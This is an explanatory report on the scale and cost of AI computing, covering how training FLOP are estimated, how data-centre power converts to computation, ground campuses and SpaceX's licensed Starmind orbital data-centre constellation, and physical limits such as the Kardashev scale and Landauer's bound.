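# Planetary-scale and space-based computing for AI, the cost of trillion-parameter training runs, and how little computation reasoning might need

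## What do parameters, FLOP and gigawatts measure?

Companies install specialised chips for artificial intelligence (AI) by the hundred thousand in data centres, and now tend to describe this computing capacity by the electrical power it draws. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX applied early in 2026 to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit, according to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) projected single training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027. Yet estimates of how much computation reasoning needs, based on the human brain, theory and very small models,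 are often far lower.

Comparing a satellite fleet with a brain requires common units and some care about where each number comes from, because few of the numbers are measurements. Companies announce capacity they have yet to build, outside analysts estimate computation from power contracts and financial filings, and chip makers publish theoretical peak speeds that no real workload reaches.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

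A language model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

A FLOP is a unit of computational work, equal to one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A task's FLOP count is the total number of these operations it needs, however long it takes. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, which chip makers advertise with the prefixes tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). Authors spell the two units almost alike ("FLOPs", "FLOPS", "flops"), so they are easy to confuse. Some older papers also use the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

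Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves, and any estimate of how much useful computation the hardware does depends on it.

### Why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and token

Most of the calculation inside a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. A layer that turns a list of 1,000 numbers into another list of 1,000 has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running sum. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 2 million for the layer. The full calculation from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes.

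Training adds a backward pass. The program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find how each number contributed to the error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite imagery, has an unusually clear derivation of the cost. The program computes how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, because the preceding layer needs that result. This is another multiplication by the same table, at 2 FLOP per parameter. It also computes how the error would change if the parameters themselves changed, which gives the direction of the adjustment, for 2 more. Hence:

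**training FLOP ≈ (2 + 2 + 2) × active parameters × tokens = 6 × active parameters × tokens**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reached the same factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting the backward pass as about twice the computation of the forward pass. European law attaches duties to models trained with more than certain amounts of computation, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on training computation. One example in the annex is an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its estimated training computation is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

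The word "active" matters because many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has layers made of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. If such a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion per token, each training token takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a twentieth of what a dense model of the same total size needs. The chips' memory must still hold all 1 trillion parameters.

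Researchers were counting active parameters before mixture-of-experts models became popular. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, did so for T5, a model with separate parts for reading and writing, in which each token passes through only half the parameters. Using total parameters in the formula for a mixture-of-experts model overstates its training computation, by a factor of 20 in the example above. The European Commission writes the formula with total parameters only for dense models, where all parameters are active.

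### Where the rule is only approximate

The derivation covers multiplication by parameters. Language models also perform attention, an operation in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and part of attention involves no parameters at all. Its cost per token grows with the context, the stretch of text that the model has in view. Kaplan and colleagues put the extra work in the forward pass at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. They also put the parameter count of a standard model at 12 × layers × width². Dividing the extra work by the usual 2 FLOP per parameter leaves a simple ratio:

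**extra work ÷ parameter work ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)**

For a model of width 8,192, a context of 4,096 tokens adds about 4% to the computation that the rule counts. The extra computation equals the rule's count at roughly 98,000 tokens and is ten times that count at a million. These are theoretical figures for standard attention, and developers of long-context models have good reason to use variants that need less computation. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines misstates this condition by comparing the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically any language model would meet the condition as the footnote states it.

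The simple rule's error is tolerable at ordinary context lengths. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, with a context of 4,096 tokens. The full counts were 1.12, 1.13 and 1.20 times the simple rule's estimates. Attention accounts for only part of the difference, because the full counts also include the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so it would accept the simple rule's estimates for all three models.

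FLOP are harder to count for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts takes forward passes before any learning happens. Many set-ups also run a second, frozen copy of the model over the same text, to keep the trained version from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts both, so a token that is written by the model, processed by the frozen copy and then used for training takes about 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per active parameter. Attempts that the developers throw away add FLOP but no training tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts only 6 FLOP per parameter and token at each step. Two papers could therefore report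 quite different totals for the same run, and the gap matters more as this stage grows. In experiments with small chess-playing models, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of computation to give reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

A gigawatt is a billion watts, a rate of energy use. To turn it into a rate of calculation, van Berkel starts from a single rack, a cabinet of connected chips, that draws 120 kilowatts and delivers about half an exaFLOP/s. For 8,000 racks:

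- Power: 8,000 × 120 kW = 960,000 kW, or about 1 gigawatt.
- Speed: 8,000 × 0.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s = 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Van Berkel rounds the speed up to "about 10^22", two and a half times the product. The product, 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is the better figure to use, and it fits the rest of his paper, where the same 8,000 racks achieve 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s in training at about 50% utilization.

The half exaFLOP/s figure also depends on number precision. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and van Berkel specifies only "8b-16b", meaning numbers stored in 8 to 16 bits. His rack, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 AI chips. NVIDIA lists it at 0.36 exaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 0.72 for 8-bit ones. The chip speeds in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, add up to exactly half those figures across the 72 chips. SemiAnalysis gives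 "dense" speeds, meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. NVIDIA's figures are very probably the doubled speeds that makers commonly quote, which hold only when the chip can skip a fixed pattern of zeros, something ordinary training does not allow.

| Basis for the rack's peak speed | Per rack, FLOP/s | 8,000 racks, FLOP/s | 100 days at 40% utilization, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense (SemiAnalysis) | 0.18 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5.0 × 10^27 |
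| 8-bit, dense (SemiAnalysis) | 0.36 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| 8- to 16-bit (van Berkel) | 0.5 × 10^18 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 4-bit, dense (SemiAnalysis) | 0.72 × 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^28 |

The last column follows from multiplying speed, utilization and time. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so on van Berkel's basis:

**4 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP**

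At that pace, the site would perform the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP of the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model in 47 seconds, if such a small job could be spread over 576,000 chips. A hundred days is a reasonable length for a large run. Van Berkel says such runs typically take several months, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, sees economic reasons not to exceed about nine months.

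The 40% figure is less certain. Van Berkel cites 40 to 70% from published papers on large-scale training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35% for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their range is for the H800, a chip that matches the H100 except for its slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning they assume lower figures, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 20%, a gigawatt site would do half the work in the example.

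Power figures need a similar check because some of a site's electricity goes to cooling and to losses on the way to the racks. The 960 megawatts above are IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. SemiAnalysis puts each chip's draw at 1.87 kilowatts including its share of cooling and supporting equipment. On that basis, the 8,000 racks need nearly 1.08 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt fleet was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Each H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s for dense 16-bit work, which gives a total of 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 0.9 × 10^21 per gigawatt. This is less than a quarter of what van Berkel's rack implies. Differences in numerical precision explain a good part of the gap, and older chips in the fleet probably explain much of the rest. A figure of 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s per gigawatt is therefore generous for sites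 already in operation.

### Running, training and discovering

A minimal reasoning system is a hypothetical system that reasons generally with the least possible computation. There is no agreed figure for that amount, and the proposed figures are hard to compare because some are for running such a system, some for training it, and some for discovering how to build it.

Running a model takes the least computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the same 2 FLOP per parameter and token, plus the attention term, for models that reason at length. Another model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters, so it needs about 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. One H100 at peak speed could do that in little more than a millisecond, but in practice it would take longer because memory access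 usually limits the speed of inference.

By the rule, training the same model on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred billion times the computation of the 1,000-token answer. The ratio is so large because the developers chose to train a very small model on an enormous amount of text. A learner that needed less text would have a smaller ratio.

Discovery is the hardest to measure. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and models they never release. R&D compute includes all of this and the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending,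 because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Cottier and colleagues had earlier estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run, but they counted only the work towards that model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's R&D compute spending.

Official accounting leaves out most of the computation spent on discovery. For the largest models, the Commission wants providers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. Providers may omit exploratory research that produced only knowledge, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore appear to need little computation to train and run, even though the parent had to be trained first.

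## How large are the proposals, from a single campus to the output of the Sun?

The largest AI sites now each use about a gigawatt (GW). SpaceX presents its satellites as a first step towards harnessing the Sun's entire output, which is about 4 × 10^17 times as much power. The table lists the main proposals between these two scales, with a few familiar quantities for comparison. A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW. "Licensed" means that a regulator has granted a permit, "announced" means that a company or its head has stated a plan, and "theoretical" means that nobody has a design ready to build.

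| Step | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI site by IT power | 1.04 GW | Operating (estimated) |
| Microsoft's Fairwater campus, Wisconsin, in 2028 | 2.26 GW | Under construction (estimated) |
| Gas plant for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus, Texas | 2.58 GW of generation | Licensed |
| OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, by 2032 | 8 GW | Announced |
| OpenAI's total capacity in 2030 | 30 GW | Announced |
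| All data centres in 2025, average use | 55 GW | Operating (estimated) |
| SpaceX satellites, first stage | 100 GW added per year | Announced |
| OpenAI's total capacity in 2033 | 250 GW | Known only from press reports |
| SpaceX satellites, second stage | 1 TW added per year | Announced |
| World electricity generation, average | 3.5 TW | Operating (measured) |
| Satellites built on the Moon | 500 to 1,000 TW added per year | Theoretical |
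| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 W | Measured; its full use is theoretical |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | Measured; its full use is theoretical |

Data centres of every kind, including those not used for AI, consumed an estimated 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.6% of the electricity the world generates. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average of 55 GW.

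### Campuses on the ground

In November 2026 the largest operating site was the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It had overtaken SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had about 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Epoch AI infers these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, from permits and, where it knows them, from the number and type of chips. It expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips against 818,000 at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI figures in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering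 the AI Revolution*.

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). If that pace held, the record would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater, at 2.26 GW. But Epoch AI's list includes planned sites only once construction has started, and builders have gone from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a site not yet on the list could still reach 3.6 GW by then.

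Companies announce much larger numbers, and these often measure different things. Meta describes Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, as a 5 GW project, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. The utility Entergy wants to build ten gas plants for the campus with a combined output of 7.54 GW, according to *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (The Lens, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that piece and is appealing in court against a decision that let Meta withhold information on the project's investment, jobs and electricity demand. Louisiana's regulator has approved three of the ten plants, which total 2.26 GW. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads, as Epoch AI usually does for companies of Meta's size, brings the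 1,632 MW to just under 2 GW. The three approved plants therefore roughly match what Epoch AI expects by 2028, and the rest of Hyperion depends heavily on the other seven, which go before the regulator in December.

The same confusion affects the reported size of the campus OpenAI is leasing in Pike County, Ohio. In *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, Deutscher (2026) based the 10 GW figure on the planned power supply. OpenAI (2026) gives about 8 GW of IT power, nearly eight times New Carlisle's. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, largely over existing power lines. The rest needs new gas plants, transmission lines, permits, environmental reviews and financing, with construction running to 2032.

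Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, had planned about 7 GW of its 10 GW target by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, is "highly confident" that the company can build 10 GW on the ground in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. By comparison, the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list total 9.1 GW, and most of them will take until 2028.

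### Longer-range targets and the money behind them

OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW of capacity by 2030 and had identified more than 8 GW of it, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The 2030 target is about sixteen times the 1.9 GW it had in 2025.

The 250 GW figure has a weaker basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly gave it to employees as a goal for 2033. *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* (Denning, 2025) equates it to a third of peak demand on the US grid, and Colvin (2025) to half of Europe's record peak. Denning also argued that nobody could build enough gas-fired plants for it in under a decade (Taipei Times, 2025). OpenAI later set a target of 30 GW for 2030, which makes the goal look even harder, because reaching 250 GW in 2033 would then require doubling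 every year.

Budgets are better evidence of near-term scale than targets are. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to $720–740 billion of capital spending, much of it on data centres and their equipment. The companies promise increases for 2027 but give no numbers. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. If accurate, the 2027 figure makes Musk's 10 GW target more credible, though money cannot guarantee the power or the chips.

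The spending is straining even these companies. Over the past year the four had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that their combined market value fell by about $900 billion after the results. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

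### What limits growth on the ground

Electricity is a more immediate problem. A data centre takes about two years to build, while the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took 15 years and $36.8 billion (Saxena, 2026, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*). Connecting a very large site to the grid can also take years because the utility may first have to build new lines. Many developers now build their own power plants alongside the computers. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* presents the Ohio campus as a model for this approach.

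On-site plants can also be delayed because buyers wait several years for large gas turbines, so some developers use many small machines instead. The permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Texas covers 620 gas engines, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, a newsletter from a company that sells data on such projects. Colossus 2 has 89 turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, but emissions rules will eventually limit SpaceX to running about 1.24 GW of its own. A temporary agreement with Mississippi covers the extra machines until July 2027.

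Hyperion shows that estimates can still change after approval. One of its three approved gas plants will cost $1.755 billion, 63% more than Entergy first estimated, according to WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026). Entergy has blamed the need to raise the ground several feet, 120-foot piles, and more expensive labour and equipment. For one transmission line, it had acquired 41 of the 320 strips of land it needed.

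Chips and memory are scarce too, so a finished building may sit unused until they arrive. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Local opposition has recently become a serious constraint. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers' counts differ slightly. The most common measure capped electrical demand, typically at 25 MW, about a fortieth of New Carlisle's IT power. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, chose outright bans by 76% and 77%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. None of the measures covered a whole state, and state law often protects projects already approved.

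The elections for governor may matter more. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing data-centre construction won in Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Analysts cited in the article expected tighter rules and some projects moving to other states, rather than broad bans. Texas had already permitted about 26 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, says she cannot stop projects that have permits. In Utah, however, lawsuits and protest have delayed the start of construction at the proposed 9 GW Stratos site.

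Satellite executives told Saxena that the votes strengthen the case for computing in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful and there are no neighbours. At Davos in January, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years (Pashankar and Grush, 2026, *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*).

Building data centres in orbit would avoid some of the limits on construction but not others. An orbital data centre needs no grid connection, gas turbine or local consent. It does need chips, memory and investors' money, so shortages of those would slow construction in orbit as much as on the ground. It also needs rockets and a licence. Rick Ward, an executive at the start-up OrbitsEdge, said that computing in orbit costs far more than computing on the ground today and that the industry would have to start with small jobs, such as processing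 satellite images on board.

### Musk's terawatts

Musk set out a much larger programme in February 2026, when SpaceX took over his AI company xAI. In the first stage, SpaceX would launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne supplying 100 kilowatts for computing:

**1,000,000 tonnes × 100 kW per tonne = 100 GW added per year**

This assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If each SpaceX Starship carried 200 tonnes, launching a million tonnes a year would take 5,000 flights, or one every 105 minutes. The proposal's second stage is to launch 1 TW a year from Earth, which at the same mass per kilowatt would take a flight about every ten minutes. For the third stage, Musk described factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher that would send 500 to 1,000 TW of satellites into deep space each year.

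These are rates of construction, so the size of the fleet depends on how long the satellites last. If they last five years, a fleet that adds 100 GW a year would level off at 500 GW, nine times the average power used by all data centres in 2025. At 1 TW a year, it would level off at 5 TW, more than the world's average electricity generation.

The million-satellite application that SpaceX filed in January is the closest thing to a formal version of the plan. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), opened it to public comment in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*. Accepting an application for filing is a procedural step that approves nothing. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for launching satellites, so even a licence on those terms would not commit the company to building a million of them.

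### The Kardashev scale

SpaceX told the FCC that the system would be a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". In *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1964), the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations solely by how much power they used. He wanted to know how far away astronomers could detect another civilization's radio signals, which depends on the power available to send them. His Type I civilization used about 4 × 10^12 W, close to humanity's consumption at the time. Type II used the output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 W, and Type III that of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 W.

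The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the three types into a continuous scale and moved Type I up to 10^16 W:

**K = (log₁₀ of power in watts − 6) ÷ 10**

Humanity uses energy in all forms at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 W, so K is about 0.73. A million satellites of 100 kilowatts each would supply 100 GW and raise K by 0.0002. Musk's lunar factories could bring humanity to Sagan's Type I after ten years of adding 1,000 TW a year, if the satellites lasted that long.

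Type II is far beyond even the lunar plan. Musk wrote that lunar manufacture could capture a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power. One per cent is 3.8 × 10^24 W, and adding 1,000 TW a year would take 3.8 billion years to reach it. A programme on that scale would need factories that build more factories. If capacity started at 1,000 TW and doubled every year, it would reach one per cent in about 32 years, but nobody knows how to make lunar industry grow that fast. SpaceX's reference to the Kardashev scale is better read as a statement of ambition than as a description of the system in its application.

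### Sunlight and heat on Earth

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight, roughly 8,500 times humanity's total energy use, which is enough to power terawatt-scale computing without moving it to space. Solar panels that deliver 40 W per square metre, averaged over night and bad weather, could supply 1 TW from 25,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sicily, though it would be difficult to find the land, store the energy and get permission to build.

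Heat becomes a physical limit at about a thousand times that scale. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so if 1,000 TW came from nuclear or fossil fuel, the heat would average about 2 W per square metre over the planet, close to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Solar power would add less, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Musk's third stage is therefore the only one of the three that is clearly too large for Earth.

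### Computing with a whole star

The physicist Freeman Dyson considered using the Sun's full output in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). He noted that energy use growing by 1% a year would reach that output in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's matter, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two or three metres thick, and dismantling the planet would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. He later explained that he meant a swarm of objects on separate orbits, since a solid shell would be mechanically impossible. He wanted astronomers to look for the infrared glow that such a swarm would emit as it absorbed starlight.

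Robert Bradbury applied the idea to computing in *Matrioshka Brains*, an essay he began in the late 1990s. He imagined several swarms nested like Russian dolls. The innermost would run hot on direct sunlight, and each outer layer would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. His rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second implies a few times 10^15 operations per joule, hundreds of times better than the rack in van Berkel's calculation. That efficiency is close to what the engineer Eric Drexler calculated for molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built. Jason Wright later found, in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres* (2023), that nesting offers little or no advantage for computation, because a single well-designed layer can extract nearly all the useful energy.

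A more fundamental bound comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat:

**minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. At that minimum, the Sun's output would be enough to erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. Van Berkel's rack uses about 2.4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP at peak speed. On the rough assumption that one FLOP erases about 1,000 bits in ordinary circuits, the rack uses about 80,000 times the minimum energy.

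Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a colder computer could erase more bits with the same energy. It would also need far more surface to shed its heat, because radiated power falls with the fourth power of temperature. At 300 K, a sphere radiating the Sun's entire output would have a radius about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K, each joule could erase ten times as many bits, but the radius would be a hundred times larger, extending well beyond Neptune. The limit also applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing its intermediate results by using extra steps and memory, so 10^47 is not an absolute ceiling on the number of operations.

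Signals also take longer to cross a larger computer. Anders Sandberg, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), examined how density, speed, energy use and signal delay constrain computers the size of planets or larger. Light takes about half an hour to cross the 300 K sphere and two days to cross the 30 K one. Such a machine could run vast numbers of separate jobs, but a single chain of reasoning would be very slow if every step needed results from the far side.

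These calculations are sound as energy budgets. They show that the Sun emits enough power for computing far beyond any current plan, and that today's chips use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. They leave out nearly all the engineering and financial questions, including how to build and repair the machines and who would pay for them. They also assume a use for 10^42 operations per second, and the Sun's output does not indicate how much computation reasoning needs.

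## Which orbital data centres have been proposed, and what has flown?

An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites whose main purpose is computing. The best-documented ones to fly so far carried one to four AI chips each. SpaceX has a US licence for up to a million satellites, each designed to hold about as much computing equipment as a full rack on the ground. Google, the start-up Starcloud, Blue Origin and several Chinese groups also have plans.

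### SpaceX's Starmind

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for a licence to operate Starmind, a constellation of data centres in space. It received a conditional licence on 25 November, the first that the United States has granted for such a constellation. Each satellite would run AI models on solar power and send the results by laser to other satellites. The FCC said in its February notice on the application that the lasers might also connect to Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. Radio would serve only as a backup for tracking and commanding the satellites.

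The first design, AI1, is wider than a Boeing 747 and carries a 120-kilowatt computing payload, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. That equals the draw of one rack in van Berkel's calculation, and roughly what the original solar wings of the International Space Station supply. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a span of 70 to 75 metres, 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and a peak power of 250 kW. An average of 175 kW also circulates, though its origin is unclear. If a million satellites averaged that much, the total would be:

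**1,000,000 × 175 kW = 175,000,000 kW = 175 GW**

This is more than three times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. The same multiplication gives 120 GW with AI1's payload and 250 GW at the reported peak. The 120 kW figure is the safest to compare with sites on the ground because it covers only the computing payload, while the higher figures may include power for lasers, thrusters and batteries. At 120 kW each, about 8,600 satellites would match New Carlisle's IT power. All three figures are design values. SpaceX has not yet flown an AI1, and it told the FCC it would use different versions of the satellite in different orbits.

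SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (March 2026), its reply to critics of the application, gives a representative layout of 998,240 satellites in four groups of about 250,000. Two groups would orbit at about 30 degrees to the equator, at altitudes of roughly 700 and 960 km. The other two, at roughly 725 and 985 km, would use sun-synchronous orbits, which are near-polar and keep almost the same angle to the Sun all year. A satellite in such an orbit that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight nearly all the time.

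These orbits would be crowded. The lower sun-synchronous group would have 22 rings within a 37 km band of altitude, each with 11,131 satellites. A ring at 725 km is about 44,600 km around, so neighbouring satellites would be 4 km apart, and one would pass any given point on the ring every half second.

### What the licence permits

IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists the four deadlines in the FCC's order, DA 26-1273. The last column of the table assumes that SpaceX does only what each deadline requires and never has to replace a satellite.

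| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Total at 120 kW each | Satellites added per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | n/a |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 684 |

SpaceX would lose the authorisation if it missed a deadline. It has twelve years to deploy half of the constellation and fourteen to deploy the rest, whereas the FCC usually allows six and nine. The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working as the FCC requires. FCC staff issued the order under delegated authority (the "DA" in its number), so opponents can still ask the commissioners to review it.

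The licence allows SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites, but it may launch fewer. The company would need new approval to exceed that number, so it has a reason to ask for the most it might ever want. It once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites, and it had just over 11,000 in space on the day of the Starmind grant. One working Starmind satellite would be enough to keep the new licence valid until November 2035.

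SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its May filing for a public share sale, it put the first deployments "as early as 2028", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). It also warned that orbital data centres relied on "unproven" technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*. The plan depends on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, which is still in testing. In November the upper stage released Starlink satellites and returned to the launch tower, where mechanical arms caught it, but the booster had exploded the day before.

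The licence is also limited to specific radio links for backup communication, tracking and command, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX had asked for the band from 18.3 to 19.3 gigahertz to send signals down to Earth but received only the upper half, and it must coordinate with federal agencies before using it. The FCC's powers come mainly from its control of radio, and Mondaq's legal commentary *Bringing Order to Orbit* treats the FCC's authority over activities that depend much less on radio as an open question. That question matters for Starmind because most objections to it concern debris, light and pollution.

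### Collisions and dead satellites

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application. The concerns on record included collisions, satellites failing before disposal, and falling debris that could hurt people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The FCC denied the petitions.

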